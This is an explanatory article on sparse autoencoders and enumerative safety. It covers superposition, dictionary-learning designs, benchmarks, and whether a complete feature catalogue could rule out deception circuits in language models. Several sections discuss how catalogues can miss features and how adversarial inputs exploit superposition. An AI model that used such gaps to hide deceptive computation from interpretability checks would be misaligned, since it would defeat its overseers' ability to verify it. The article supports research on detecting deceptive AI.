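# Sparse autoencoders and enumerative safety: cataloguing the features a language model represents

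## What enumerative safety requires and why superposition makes it hard

Enumerative safety is the proposal to list every feature a neural network represents and use the complete list to show that the network lacks certain dangerous mechanisms, such as one for deceiving its users. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks from their weights and internal signals. The main tool for making this list is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that splits those signals into very many parts, many of which people can name. Whether the list can be complete depends a good deal on how networks store features. If superposition, the leading account of that storage, is right, the features are hard to count.

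### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token, every layer computes a vector of numbers called an activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and later layers take their input from that sum. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the residual stream is a vector of 512 numbers for each token.

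A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents, such as the text being in French or a bracket still being open. If every feature had its own number in the activation, listing the features would be routine. Some image classifiers come close to this. InceptionV1, for example, has neurons (the individual numbers output by a layer's nonlinear step) that fire for curves or for dog heads. But neurons that respond to a single feature seem to be rare in language models, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observed. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

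The residual stream is even harder to interpret one coordinate at a time, because its coordinates are arbitrary. If we rotate the whole stream and undo the rotation in the surrounding weights, the model behaves the same, but every coordinate has a different value. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found the stream's coordinates no easier to interpret than random directions.

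Researchers therefore look for features as directions in the space of activations. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each feature as one such direction, and an activation is a weighted sum of these directions. If two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, and their directions are W₁ and W₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage and colleagues also give a mechanical reason to expect linear representations. Most of the arithmetic in a network is matrix multiplication, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a direction in one step, which it could not do with a more complicated format. The hypothesis covers only how feature strengths combine into an activation. Computing those strengths, such as working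 out whether a sentence is sarcastic, may still take any amount of nonlinear computation.

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish a weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts are directions, from a strong form, that all of them are. The strong form has reported counterexamples. Days of the week and months, for instance, seem to lie on circles in two-dimensional planes, though there are other interpretations of that result. The weak form is enough for finding a few useful features, but a complete list of directions needs something close to the strong form, because it would miss any feature represented in another way.

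There is also no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat" does. It could be any property that people understand, but that would exclude any chemistry a protein-folding model might have discovered that chemists don't yet know. They settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. The problem with the second definition is the most serious for safety, because a safety catalogue especially needs to include unfamiliar features.

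### The proposal and its authors' correction

Elhage and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Behavioural tests provide only weak grounds because they cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Elhage and colleagues suggested generalising over the model's features instead. Nobody can check every possible input, but a given network has a fixed set of features, and someone who had identified all of them could make claims about every feature in the model. They argued that this would be a significant step towards showing that certain circuits (sets of features and the weights between them that together carry out a computation) do not exist. They also thought it would help with "unknown unknowns", since a person reading through a full inventory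 of features might find a mechanism that nobody had thought to look for.

In a footnote, the same researchers point out that a model that has to represent the world will also represent the unsavoury behaviour in it. It can hardly summarise a detective novel or recognise a phishing email without some representation of lying. A safety claim therefore can't depend on the inventory having no entry for deception, and the presence of such features doesn't show that the model deceives. It might be more useful to show that all such features "do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z". If X is the computation that settles what the model tells a user about its own work, for example, the claim is that no deception feature feeds into it.

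This claim is better but harder to establish. Checking that an entry is missing requires only a list. The claim about circuits requires a list of every deception feature, a description of each that is good enough to identify it, and a map of the connections from those features to X, Y and Z. Because the claim covers all deception features, one unlisted feature is enough to invalidate it, even if researchers have correctly described thousands of others.

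Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, restated the aim a year later in *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023). He wrote that safety requires claims like "a model will never lie". Such claims cover the worst case, including inputs unlike anything in the training data, whereas machine learning normally deals with averages over a distribution of inputs. He thought the only thing that might make this easier is that perhaps only "deliberate" failures matter, but conceded that it was very unclear how to define "deliberate". A complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over", but researchers would first have to solve superposition and then find a way to handle the huge number of features. He called the idea "vague, highly speculative" and thought the whole research direction had a significant chance of not working.

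The usual definition of enumerative safety comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who credit the idea to the 2022 paper. They describe it as an ambitious dream of explaining a model's computations in human-understandable terms through a complete list of its features, and thereby guaranteeing that the model will not perform dangerous behaviours such as deception. A "guarantee" is a stronger claim than a "significant step", and researchers dispute whether even a complete list could provide a guarantee.

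Only a handful of features are alarming, but Olah argues for cataloguing all of them because people who look for one particular thing tend to find it whether or not it is there. Suppose researchers train a linear probe, a linear classifier fitted to activations with labelled examples, to detect dog heads in an image model. The probe will succeed one layer too early, in a layer that has features for snouts, fur and eyes but none for a dog's head, because those parts together predict the head very well. A simpler check would flag any new activation that points in the same direction as activations from known cases of manipulation. Elhage and colleagues warn that superposition undermines this check too, because it gives unrelated features overlapping directions.

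### Five features in two dimensions

A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. If a model kept to that limit, researchers could in principle find one interpretable direction, subtract it from every activation, and repeat until nothing remained. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so superposition leaves room for many more features than dimensions. It also rules out the subtraction method, because removing one feature's direction removes part of other features.

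To see when superposition happens, Elhage and colleagues built networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network receives a list x of feature values that the researchers generate themselves, so they know the true features, unlike in a language model. The network compresses x into a shorter vector h = Wx, then approximately reconstructs x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and b is a learned offset. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. In one experiment, the network had to fit five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When all five were active on every input, it gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions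 forming a pentagon.

The pentagon represents five features as directions of length 1 in a plane, 72 degrees apart and numbered in order around the circle. The dot product of the activation with a feature's direction gives a reading of that feature's strength. The dot product of neighbouring directions is cos 72° = 0.31, and that of directions two steps apart is cos 144° = −0.81. Adding a bias of −0.31 to each reading and applying a ReLU gives the following results when every active feature has strength 1.

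| Active features | Raw readings on features 1 to 5 | Readings after the bias and the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2, neighbours | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1.00, 1.00, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3, not neighbours | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When feature 1 is active alone, its two neighbours have false readings of 0.31. The bias removes these but also reduces the true reading to 0.69, and trained networks compensate by lengthening the directions a little. When two neighbouring features are active together, both still have positive readings. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, both of their readings fall to zero, and feature 2, which is absent, has a reading of 0.62 − 0.31 = 0.31. A better readout would not help, because the directions of features 1 and 3 add up to a vector of length 0.62 along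 direction 2, so the activation is identical to the one that feature 2 produces by itself at strength 0.62. An analyst with a complete, correctly labelled list of all five directions would still be wrong about which features are active in this input.

Training can settle on this arrangement, despite its failures, because the ReLU and sparsity reduce the loss from overlap. For a version of the network without the ReLU, the loss is roughly Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. In that linear network, overlap never lowers the total loss. With the ReLU, a negative overlap adds no loss as long as only one feature is active, and a small bias cancels small positive overlaps. Features can still interfere when several are active at once, but sparsity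 makes this rare. If each of the five features is active independently with probability p, inputs with a single active feature outnumber inputs with just two non-neighbouring ones by (1 − p) to p. That ratio is 9 to 1 when each feature is absent 90% of the time and 99 to 1 when each is absent 99% of the time.

"Rare" here means rare in the training data, but Olah's "never" was about the worst case, and an adversary can deliberately choose inputs that are rare in that data. Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed in their toy networks, the networks' vulnerability to small adversarial changes in the input more than tripled.

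The nonlinear step also means that a poor score from a linear readout is only weak evidence that a feature is absent. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, in which two features share one dimension with opposite signs. As the features become sparser, a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of their variation, while the best linear readout still recovers only half.

Nobody can check directly whether large language models work like the toy models, because nobody knows their true features. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition would probably carry over, but were much less sure about the tidy geometry. They could point to InceptionV1, where polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers, as the theory predicts if higher-level features are rarer. But polysemantic neurons have other possible causes. Shi and colleagues note that if two perpendicular features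 sit at 45 degrees to the neurons, each neuron responds to both, even though the features do not overlap. They also describe small networks with more than enough neurons for their features, in which random initialisation still leaves several features on one neuron. In 2026 some researchers went further and argued that superposition was the wrong explanation.

If the diagnosis is right, the list of features could be extremely long. Elhage and colleagues remark that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including some of the paper's authors, who presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens. A model can represent features this sparse in superposition with very little interference.

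### Three ways out

The same paper counts any method that lets researchers enumerate all the features as a "solution to superposition". Enumerating the features is equivalent to unfolding the model into a larger, imaginary network in which every feature has its own neuron. With the full list of feature directions, researchers can use compressed sensing to convert an activation, with high probability, into that of the larger network. If they have the larger network instead, they can get the list of features from its neurons. The researchers saw three routes to a solution, all feasible in toy models but, they thought, very difficult in a modern language model.

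One approach is to train models that have no superposition. This is easy in toy models, where a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations makes the network drop its less important features. But removing superposition hurts performance, since a network with superposition probably performs like a considerably larger one without it. "Toy Models of Superposition" presents mixture-of-experts models as a possible way around this, because they use only a fraction of their neurons on any token and so could dedicate neurons to rare features. Four years later, Shi and colleagues had found no direct test of the prediction that such models have less superposition.

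Another approach is to leave the model alone and look afterwards for an overcomplete basis, a set of more directions than there are dimensions, in which every activation is a sum of a few directions. Mathematicians call this sparse coding or dictionary learning. It doesn't reduce the model's performance, but nobody knows in advance how many directions to look for, and training has already fixed how much they overlap. The problem is also enormous. For a very large model, Elhage and colleagues imagined a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, which researchers might have to factor into something a thousand or more times larger.

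Hybrid approaches combine the two by training a model to have somewhat less superposition and then searching for directions in what remains. A small reduction in superposition should barely increase the loss, because training stops roughly where a little more or a little less makes no difference to it.

Sparse autoencoders look for an overcomplete basis after the language model has been trained. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs only on unlabelled activations from small Pythia models, and a single run took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Each unit of the autoencoder, called a latent, has its own direction. The latents and their directions make up a dictionary. A dictionary with a description for every latent is a catalogue, which enumerative safety would use as the basis for its argument.

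### Five tests for a catalogue

For a catalogue to support a claim like the one about circuits X, Y and Z, it has to pass five tests.

The most obvious requirement is coverage, the share of the model's features that have a latent of their own. Researchers don't have the true list of features, so they judge coverage indirectly, for example by measuring how much worse the model performs when it runs on reconstructed activations. When Cunningham and colleagues tried this at one layer of Pythia-70M, perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose from 25 to 40 because the dictionary had lost something the model used.

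Each entry in the catalogue must also correspond to exactly one feature. A latent might instead represent part of a feature, or two features combined. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent for apostrophes that did not activate on many of them, because other latents activated on the apostrophes in words like "don't" and "we'll". They also varied the penalty that trades accuracy for sparsity, and the curve of accuracy against sparsity was smooth, with no bend. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide up the space. If that holds generally, there is no definite set of features to catalogue.

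The labels also have to be correct. In practice, a statement about all deception features covers only the latents that a person or program labelled as deception. In the same study, GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, and the researchers scored each one by the correlation between the activity predicted from it and the latent's real activity. The first five latents in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

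Researchers also need to know how the features in a catalogue affect behaviour, which accurate labels can leave open. They can easily read information out of a network that the network never uses. For example, Shi and colleagues report that the logical AND of every pair of input features can be read out of suitable random, untrained networks. To show whether a feature takes part in a circuit, researchers have to intervene on it and measure what changes.

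Lastly, the catalogue must stay valid on inputs unlike those it was built from. In the toy networks, features that tend to occur together had nearly perpendicular directions. Superposition can therefore seem to disappear on a narrow slice of data, where simple methods work well. Elhage and colleagues warned against being reassured by this, because a safety claim needs an account of the mechanism that holds across the full range of inputs and outside it.

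## Training a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations

To make a sparse autoencoder, researchers pick a place in the language model, run a large amount of text through the model, and record the activations there. They then train the autoencoder to rebuild those activations from as few latents as possible, and check how many latents never fire. Each of these choices affects which features get a latent, so a catalogue can be missing features even before labelling begins.

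### From recorded activations to a dictionary

Researchers often take activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, because they expected the middle layer to contain interesting abstract features. It also took less compute than using the MLP, the part of each transformer layer whose neurons process one token at a time, because the residual stream has fewer dimensions.

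To collect training data, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, ran 40 million passages of text through an earlier and much smaller model and kept the activations for 250 tokens from each passage. They shuffled the activations so that every training batch drew on varied passages. They trained on about 8 billion activations and used each only once, because repeating data gave worse results.

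Activations differ in size from one model to another. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) correct for this by multiplying all the activations by one constant so that their average length is √n, where n is the number of dimensions. A given sparsity setting then has roughly the same effect in different models.

The autoencoder itself has two parts. The encoder computes a strength for every latent:

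fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here x is the activation, wᵢ is the direction that the encoder reads for latent i, and bᵢ is a learned offset. A negative offset keeps the latent silent when x overlaps only slightly with its direction, as in the pentagon example. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

Each dᵢ is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction, and b is a constant vector that is the same for every token. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the average, over the recorded activations, of

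‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which multiplies the strength of each active latent by the length of its direction and adds up the results. The coefficient λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Researchers want a low L0, the average number of latents active on a token, but they use the L1 penalty instead because a count changes in jumps and gradient descent can't minimize it directly.

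Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every fᵢ and doubling every dᵢ. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every direction's length at 1. The Anthropic team later let the lengths vary and put them into the penalty instead, and believed this was the most important change they had made to their method.

Anthropic published results for several values of λ. These come from dictionaries of 131,072 latents on the residual stream of a four-layer model:

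| λ | Average active latents per token (L0) | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 0.10 | 96% |
| 5 | 33 | 0.16 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.25 | 84% |

"Loss recovered" measures how well the language model predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction. A score of 100% means it predicts as well as it does with the original activation, and 0% means it predicts as badly as when the activation is set to zero. A person can read nine active latents more easily than 82, but the shorter description leaves out more of what the model was using, so none of the three rows is the correct one.

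Some latents stop firing during training. In a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability team attributes this to the L1 penalty, which it says silences latents before they find a useful direction. Once a latent is silent on every input, the ReLU passes no gradient back to it, so ordinary training can't revive it. Anthropic's recipe starts the penalty's coefficient, λ, at zero and raises it over the first 5% of training. It counts a latent as dead if it stays silent for 10 million samples. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead in Anthropic's experiments on small models, but about 65% were dead in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

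Bricken and colleagues had to intervene four times during training to revive dead latents. Each time, they found the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps and pointed each one toward an activation that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly. They also found nearly dead latents that fired on roughly one token in ten million. Almost none of these were interpretable, and the researchers suspected they were artifacts of training. Counting every latent that fires can therefore overstate how many features a dictionary has found.

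### The first dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". They had first tried to train models without superposition, one of three approaches Elhage and colleagues had proposed, but had given up. Even when only one neuron could fire at a time, individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

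They explained this with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens in the other cases, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the neuron that mixes two features, even without superposition.

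The researchers chose a sparse autoencoder over more powerful dictionary learning algorithms for two reasons. First, sparse autoencoders scale easily to billions of activations. Second, a very powerful algorithm might recover features that the model itself can't access. A sparse autoencoder is built much like the model's own MLP layers, so it should be about as good as they are at extracting features. The second concern is sensible for a safety catalogue, because we can't predict what the model will do from features it can't access.

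The main dictionary had 4,096 latents. One of them fired on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was most active. No single neuron was equivalent. The neuron whose activity matched the latent best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers removed the latent's contribution from the activations, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. They also trained a second transformer from a different random start, and its dictionary had a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first. This suggests that the latent reflects something models learn from this data, though the researchers had picked it partly because it was easy to test.

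The whole dictionary recovered 79% of the loss that the MLP layer accounts for, and a larger dictionary of 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues advised taking these numbers with "a significant grain of salt", because they expected a long tail of features, with each further gain in recovered loss requiring more latents than the last.

As a control, they also shuffled the weights of the trained transformer, which destroys whatever it had learned, and trained a dictionary on its activations. Many of the resulting latents fired on one particular token, such as "span" or "file". These are so easy to describe that the median score from automated interpretation, in which a language model writes and tests the descriptions, was higher for the shuffled model than for the real one. The real model's latents did better with human raters and in tests of how latents affect the output.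 So readable latents can partly reflect what is in the text rather than what the model has learned.

At about the same time, Cunningham and colleagues published their work on the Pythia models, which have several layers. They used the same directions for the encoder and decoder, which halves the memory needed. Bricken and colleagues kept the two sets of directions separate and found that when latents had similar decoder directions, their encoder directions tilted away from each other, which makes the latents easier to tell apart.

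The Pythia study's main contribution was to compare its dictionary with older ways of finding directions, such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. In the early layers, the dictionary's latents had much better interpretability scores than the alternatives. By layer 4 they scored about the same as independent component analysis, another older method, and in the final layer they had hardly any advantage. The researchers thought the scoring method might partly account for this, since late features are often easier to explain by their effect on the output, and GPT-4 had seen only the inputs.

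The researchers also tested whether the latents were useful for changing the model's behaviour. The model had to complete sentences like "Alice gave a snack to", where an earlier clause names the other person. To make it answer with a different name, they replaced parts of its activations with those from a sentence containing that name. They needed to replace fewer latents than principal components to get the same effect. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the advantage came at least partly from the penalty.

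### Shrinkage and its repairs

The L1 penalty also makes the dictionary less accurate. It penalizes how strongly a latent fires as well as whether it fires, so training makes every active latent weaker than it should be. Researchers call this shrinkage.

Take one latent whose direction has length 1, and an activation that lies along this direction with strength x. If the latent fires with strength f, the loss is

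(x − f)² + λf

The slope of the loss with respect to f is −2(x − f) + λ, which is zero when f = x − λ/2. With x = 2 and λ = 0.5, the loss is lowest at f = 1.75, where it is 0.0625 + 0.875 = 0.9375. At the accurate value, f = 2, the loss is 1. The penalty lowers f by the same 0.25 for any x of at least 0.25, so a feature with strength 0.5 loses half its strength, and one with strength 0.2 drops to zero.

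*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces shrinkage to 1996 work by the statistician Robert Tibshirani, and credits Wright and Sharkey with identifying it in sparse autoencoders in 2024. Lowering λ reduces the shrinkage but lets more latents fire. This one parameter controls both which latents are active and how strong they are, and most later designs separate the two.

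To compare them, suppose a dictionary has three latents with perpendicular directions of length 1, and the features are stronger on token A than on token B.

| Design | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 2.0, 0.9, 0.6 | 1.2, 0.2, 0.1 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty, λ = 0.5 | 1.75, 0.65, 0.35 | 0.95, 0, 0 |
| Gated or JumpReLU, with a cut-off at 0.25 | 2.0, 0.9, 0.6 | 1.2, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 2.0, 0.9, 0 | 1.2, 0.2, 0 |
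| BatchTopK, average of 2 per token | 2.0, 0.9, 0.6 | 1.2, 0, 0 |

A Gated autoencoder's encoder has two paths. One determines which latents are active, and the other estimates their strengths. The L1 penalty applies only to the first path, as *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, so it doesn't shrink the estimated strengths. This design makes the encoder more complicated, and researchers still have to find a value of λ that gives the sparsity they want.

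JumpReLU gets a similar result by giving each latent its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty can then apply to the number of active latents, L0, regardless of their strengths. But this brings back the problem that a count has no slope, so training has to use an approximate gradient near each threshold. Decode Research, which maintains an open training library, lists the penalty, a starting threshold and a "bandwidth" for the approximation among the settings for this design.

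TopK has no penalty. It keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is exactly k and there is no shrinkage. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, however much there is to represent. In the table, TopK drops a feature of strength 0.6 from token A and keeps one of strength 0.2 on token B.

BatchTopK relaxes the requirement that exactly k latents fire on each token. It keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so k is only the average number per token. During training, whether a latent fires on one token therefore depends on the other tokens in the batch. This dependence is undesirable in a finished catalogue, so researchers switch to a fixed threshold when they use the dictionary.

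A replication in the Transformer Circuits Thread confirmed that both Gated and TopK autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately than the L1 design at the same sparsity, and found little difference between the two.

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, address feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing wherever a more specific one has taken over its role. This can happen in a large dictionary because the pressure for sparsity favours very specific latents. Matryoshka training requires the first part of the dictionary, say the first 1,000 latents, to rebuild the activation alone, then requires the same of the first 4,000, and so on up to the full dictionary. The early latents tend to stay general because they have to rebuild the activation without the more specific ones. The full dictionary usually rebuilds activations slightly less well than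 it would without this requirement, because its early latents have to work both alone and as part of each larger set.

In the standard versions of all these designs, a latent's activation is never negative, so two features that point in opposite directions need two latents. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* questions this requirement and proposes latents that can be positive or negative. A catalogue built from such latents could have one entry where a standard one has two, even for the same model.

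### Reading outputs, computations and several layers

A dictionary for the middle of the residual stream covers one point in the model. To cover every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers, *Llama Scope* (2024) trained 256 dictionaries, in two sizes at each of four kinds of site per layer.

A dictionary trained on the residual stream shows what information is available at that point in the model, because the stream contains whatever earlier layers have written and not erased. A dictionary trained on the output of a single attention or MLP block captures only what that block adds, so it is better for finding where a feature enters the stream.

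Neither dictionary shows how the model computed a feature, which matters for claims about circuits. A transcoder is a variant that addresses this by predicting an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its loss is ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity term, where y is the true output and ŷ is the prediction. Each latent reads from one direction and writes to another. Researchers can see how strongly one latent can feed a latent in a later layer by comparing the direction the first writes to with the direction the second reads from. Shi and colleagues class transcoders as functional replacements because they stand in for part of the network's computation. But a replacement can match the original's output on ordinary text while computing it by different steps, so researchers need to check any circuit traced through transcoders against the real model.

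A model can also spread a feature over several layers, which is called cross-layer superposition. If layers 10 and 11 each write half of a feature, a dictionary trained on layer 10's output captures only half of it, possibly mixed with halves of other features. This was another reason for Templeton and colleagues to prefer the residual stream, which adds up the contributions of all the layers so far. But a dictionary trained on the stream at layer 11 would still not capture anything that layer 12 contributes. And since the stream carries features forward, dictionaries for successive layers will list many of the same features, so adding up their entries would count those features several times.

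A crosscoder reads several layers together and describes them with one shared set of latents. For a latent i, the encoder adds up evidence from every layer l, and the decoder has a separate direction for each:

fᵢ = ReLU(Σₗ wᵢˡ·xˡ + bᵢ)  and  x̂ˡ = bˡ + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢˡ

The loss adds up the errors at all the layers, and the penalty for each latent uses the total length of its directions. If dᵢˡ is long at layers 10 to 14 and close to zero elsewhere, the feature is present in those layers, and it has one entry in the catalogue instead of five. A crosscoder is large because every latent needs a set of weights for every layer. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic describe a set-up with learned thresholds that they use for both sparse autoencoders and crosscoders. Researchers can also train a crosscoder on two models instead of two layers, to look for features that only one of the models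 has.

### The choice of training text

Training can create a latent only for a feature that occurs in the recorded activations often enough to affect the loss noticeably. The loss is an average over tokens, so a very rare feature adds almost nothing to it. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations, in which a feature present on one token in a million would appear about 8,000 times, and one present on one token in a billion about eight times. They used so much data partly because they expected rarer features to be harder to find. As they added latents they kept finding rarer features, and they concluded that they had not found every feature in even their one-layer model.

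The subject matter of the text also affects which latents the autoencoder learns. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) mapped 16,384 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma models. Many of these latents concern programming, probably because the training data contained a lot of code.

The choice between web pages and chats also affects which features the autoencoder learns. Some features may be active only when a model is talking to a user, such as one that precedes a refusal. If the recorded text is all web pages, these features contribute nothing to the loss, so training doesn't push any latent to represent them. This is a problem for cataloguing deception, because the web has many stories about lying but few examples of the model being studied misleading its own user.

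Latents can sometimes fire on kinds of input that were absent from training. Templeton and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder only on activations from text, but its latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also fired on pictures of the bridge. This happens because the model uses the same direction for the bridge in text and in images. It doesn't help the autoencoder learn a feature that the training text never activates.

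### Whether better reconstruction means a better dictionary

The case for most of the new designs rested on one comparison, of how accurately autoencoders rebuild activations at the same L0. This comparison is not enough on its own. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with one active latent each time, without explaining anything.

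SAEBench trained over 200 autoencoders, covering seven designs and three dictionary sizes, and scored them on eight measures. The designs were the six described above and p-annealing, which gradually changes the L1 penalty into something closer to a count of active latents. Most of the results come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of about 65,000 latents.

With fewer than 100 latents active per token, BatchTopK reconstructed activations best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and the original ReLU design. Reconstruction was not a good guide to several of the other measures, on which the order was different. Matryoshka, fifth on reconstruction, did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of sparsity. P-annealing consistently had less absorption than Gated, although Gated was better on loss recovered. The original ReLU design came first on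 one test, detecting a concept with a single latent, when more than 200 latents were active.

Among the measures that favoured Matryoshka, RAVEL tests whether researchers can change one fact without changing related ones, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse profession with gender, deletes the latents most associated with gender, and checks whether the classifier gets better at identifying professions. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents for one category and checks that only that category's classifier becomes less accurate.

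Karvonen and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and interpretability scores for every design, but absorption and spurious correlation removal got worse for most designs, with Matryoshka the main exception. These declines count against a plan that relies on enlarging the dictionary until it is complete. But on the smaller Pythia-160M, Matryoshka had no such advantage at removing spurious correlations. The researchers suspected that the small model represented the test concepts too weakly for a fair comparison.

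A year later, Chanin (2026), a co-author of the benchmark, cast doubt on part of this evidence. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tested six measures of the kind used in SAEBench and advised researchers to stop using two of them, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. When the tests deleted 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. With ten latents deleted, the spurious correlation removal score still fell for two of the four autoencoders. Chanin also used artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, so that he could check how many of them a dictionary had found. On these, spurious correlation removal gave higher scores to worse dictionaries when many latents were deleted.

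Two of the five results in Matryoshka's favour are therefore weak evidence. RAVEL's overall score held up well in the audit, while single-latent concept detection was noisier. Chanin did not test the absorption measure, because it diagnoses one particular failure and isn't meant as a general score. Matryoshka training was designed to reduce that failure, so a good result there is welcome but is little evidence about the rest of the dictionary. The finding that better reconstruction doesn't reliably bring better results on other measures still holds, though less evidence supports it than in 2025.

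Small improvements are even harder to judge. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder, each from three random starts, and found that only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. Chanin concluded that the benchmark is not yet precise enough to guide most choices of training settings. Researchers therefore have a strong practical reason to keep optimising reconstruction despite its known limits, because they can measure it most consistently.

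*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) applies a new framework to all 252 SAEBench autoencoders and reports latents that mix several meanings or duplicate one another. Shi and colleagues report that on several common evaluations, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones.

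## Choosing the dictionary's size and measuring what it misses

Researchers have to fix the number of latents before training, without knowing how many features the model represents. A small dictionary has no room for rare features. A very large one takes a lot of compute to train, and many of its latents may never fire. Benchmarks don't settle the choice, because they compare dictionaries with each other rather than with the model's true list of features. To judge what a dictionary misses, researchers can look for latents for concepts the model certainly represents, or study the part of each activation that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. Both approaches suggest that even the largest dictionaries leave out a lot.

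### Looking for the London boroughs

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Earlier researchers had mostly used the method on much smaller models. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

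Explaining 65% of the variance still leaves a large error. Variance is a squared quantity, so if 35% of it is missing, the error is typically √0.35 ≈ 0.59 times the activation's distance from the average activation.

Many of the latents in the larger dictionaries were also dead:

| Latents | Dead | Alive | One over the number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
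| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

The largest dictionary had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only a little over four times as many live ones.

To test coverage, the researchers started from a concept and searched for its latent. They gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded which latents fired on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then described what each of the five strongest latents fires on. A person read the descriptions and decided whether any singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing. A description like "mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" failed, but one that said "especially Richard Feynman" barely passed.

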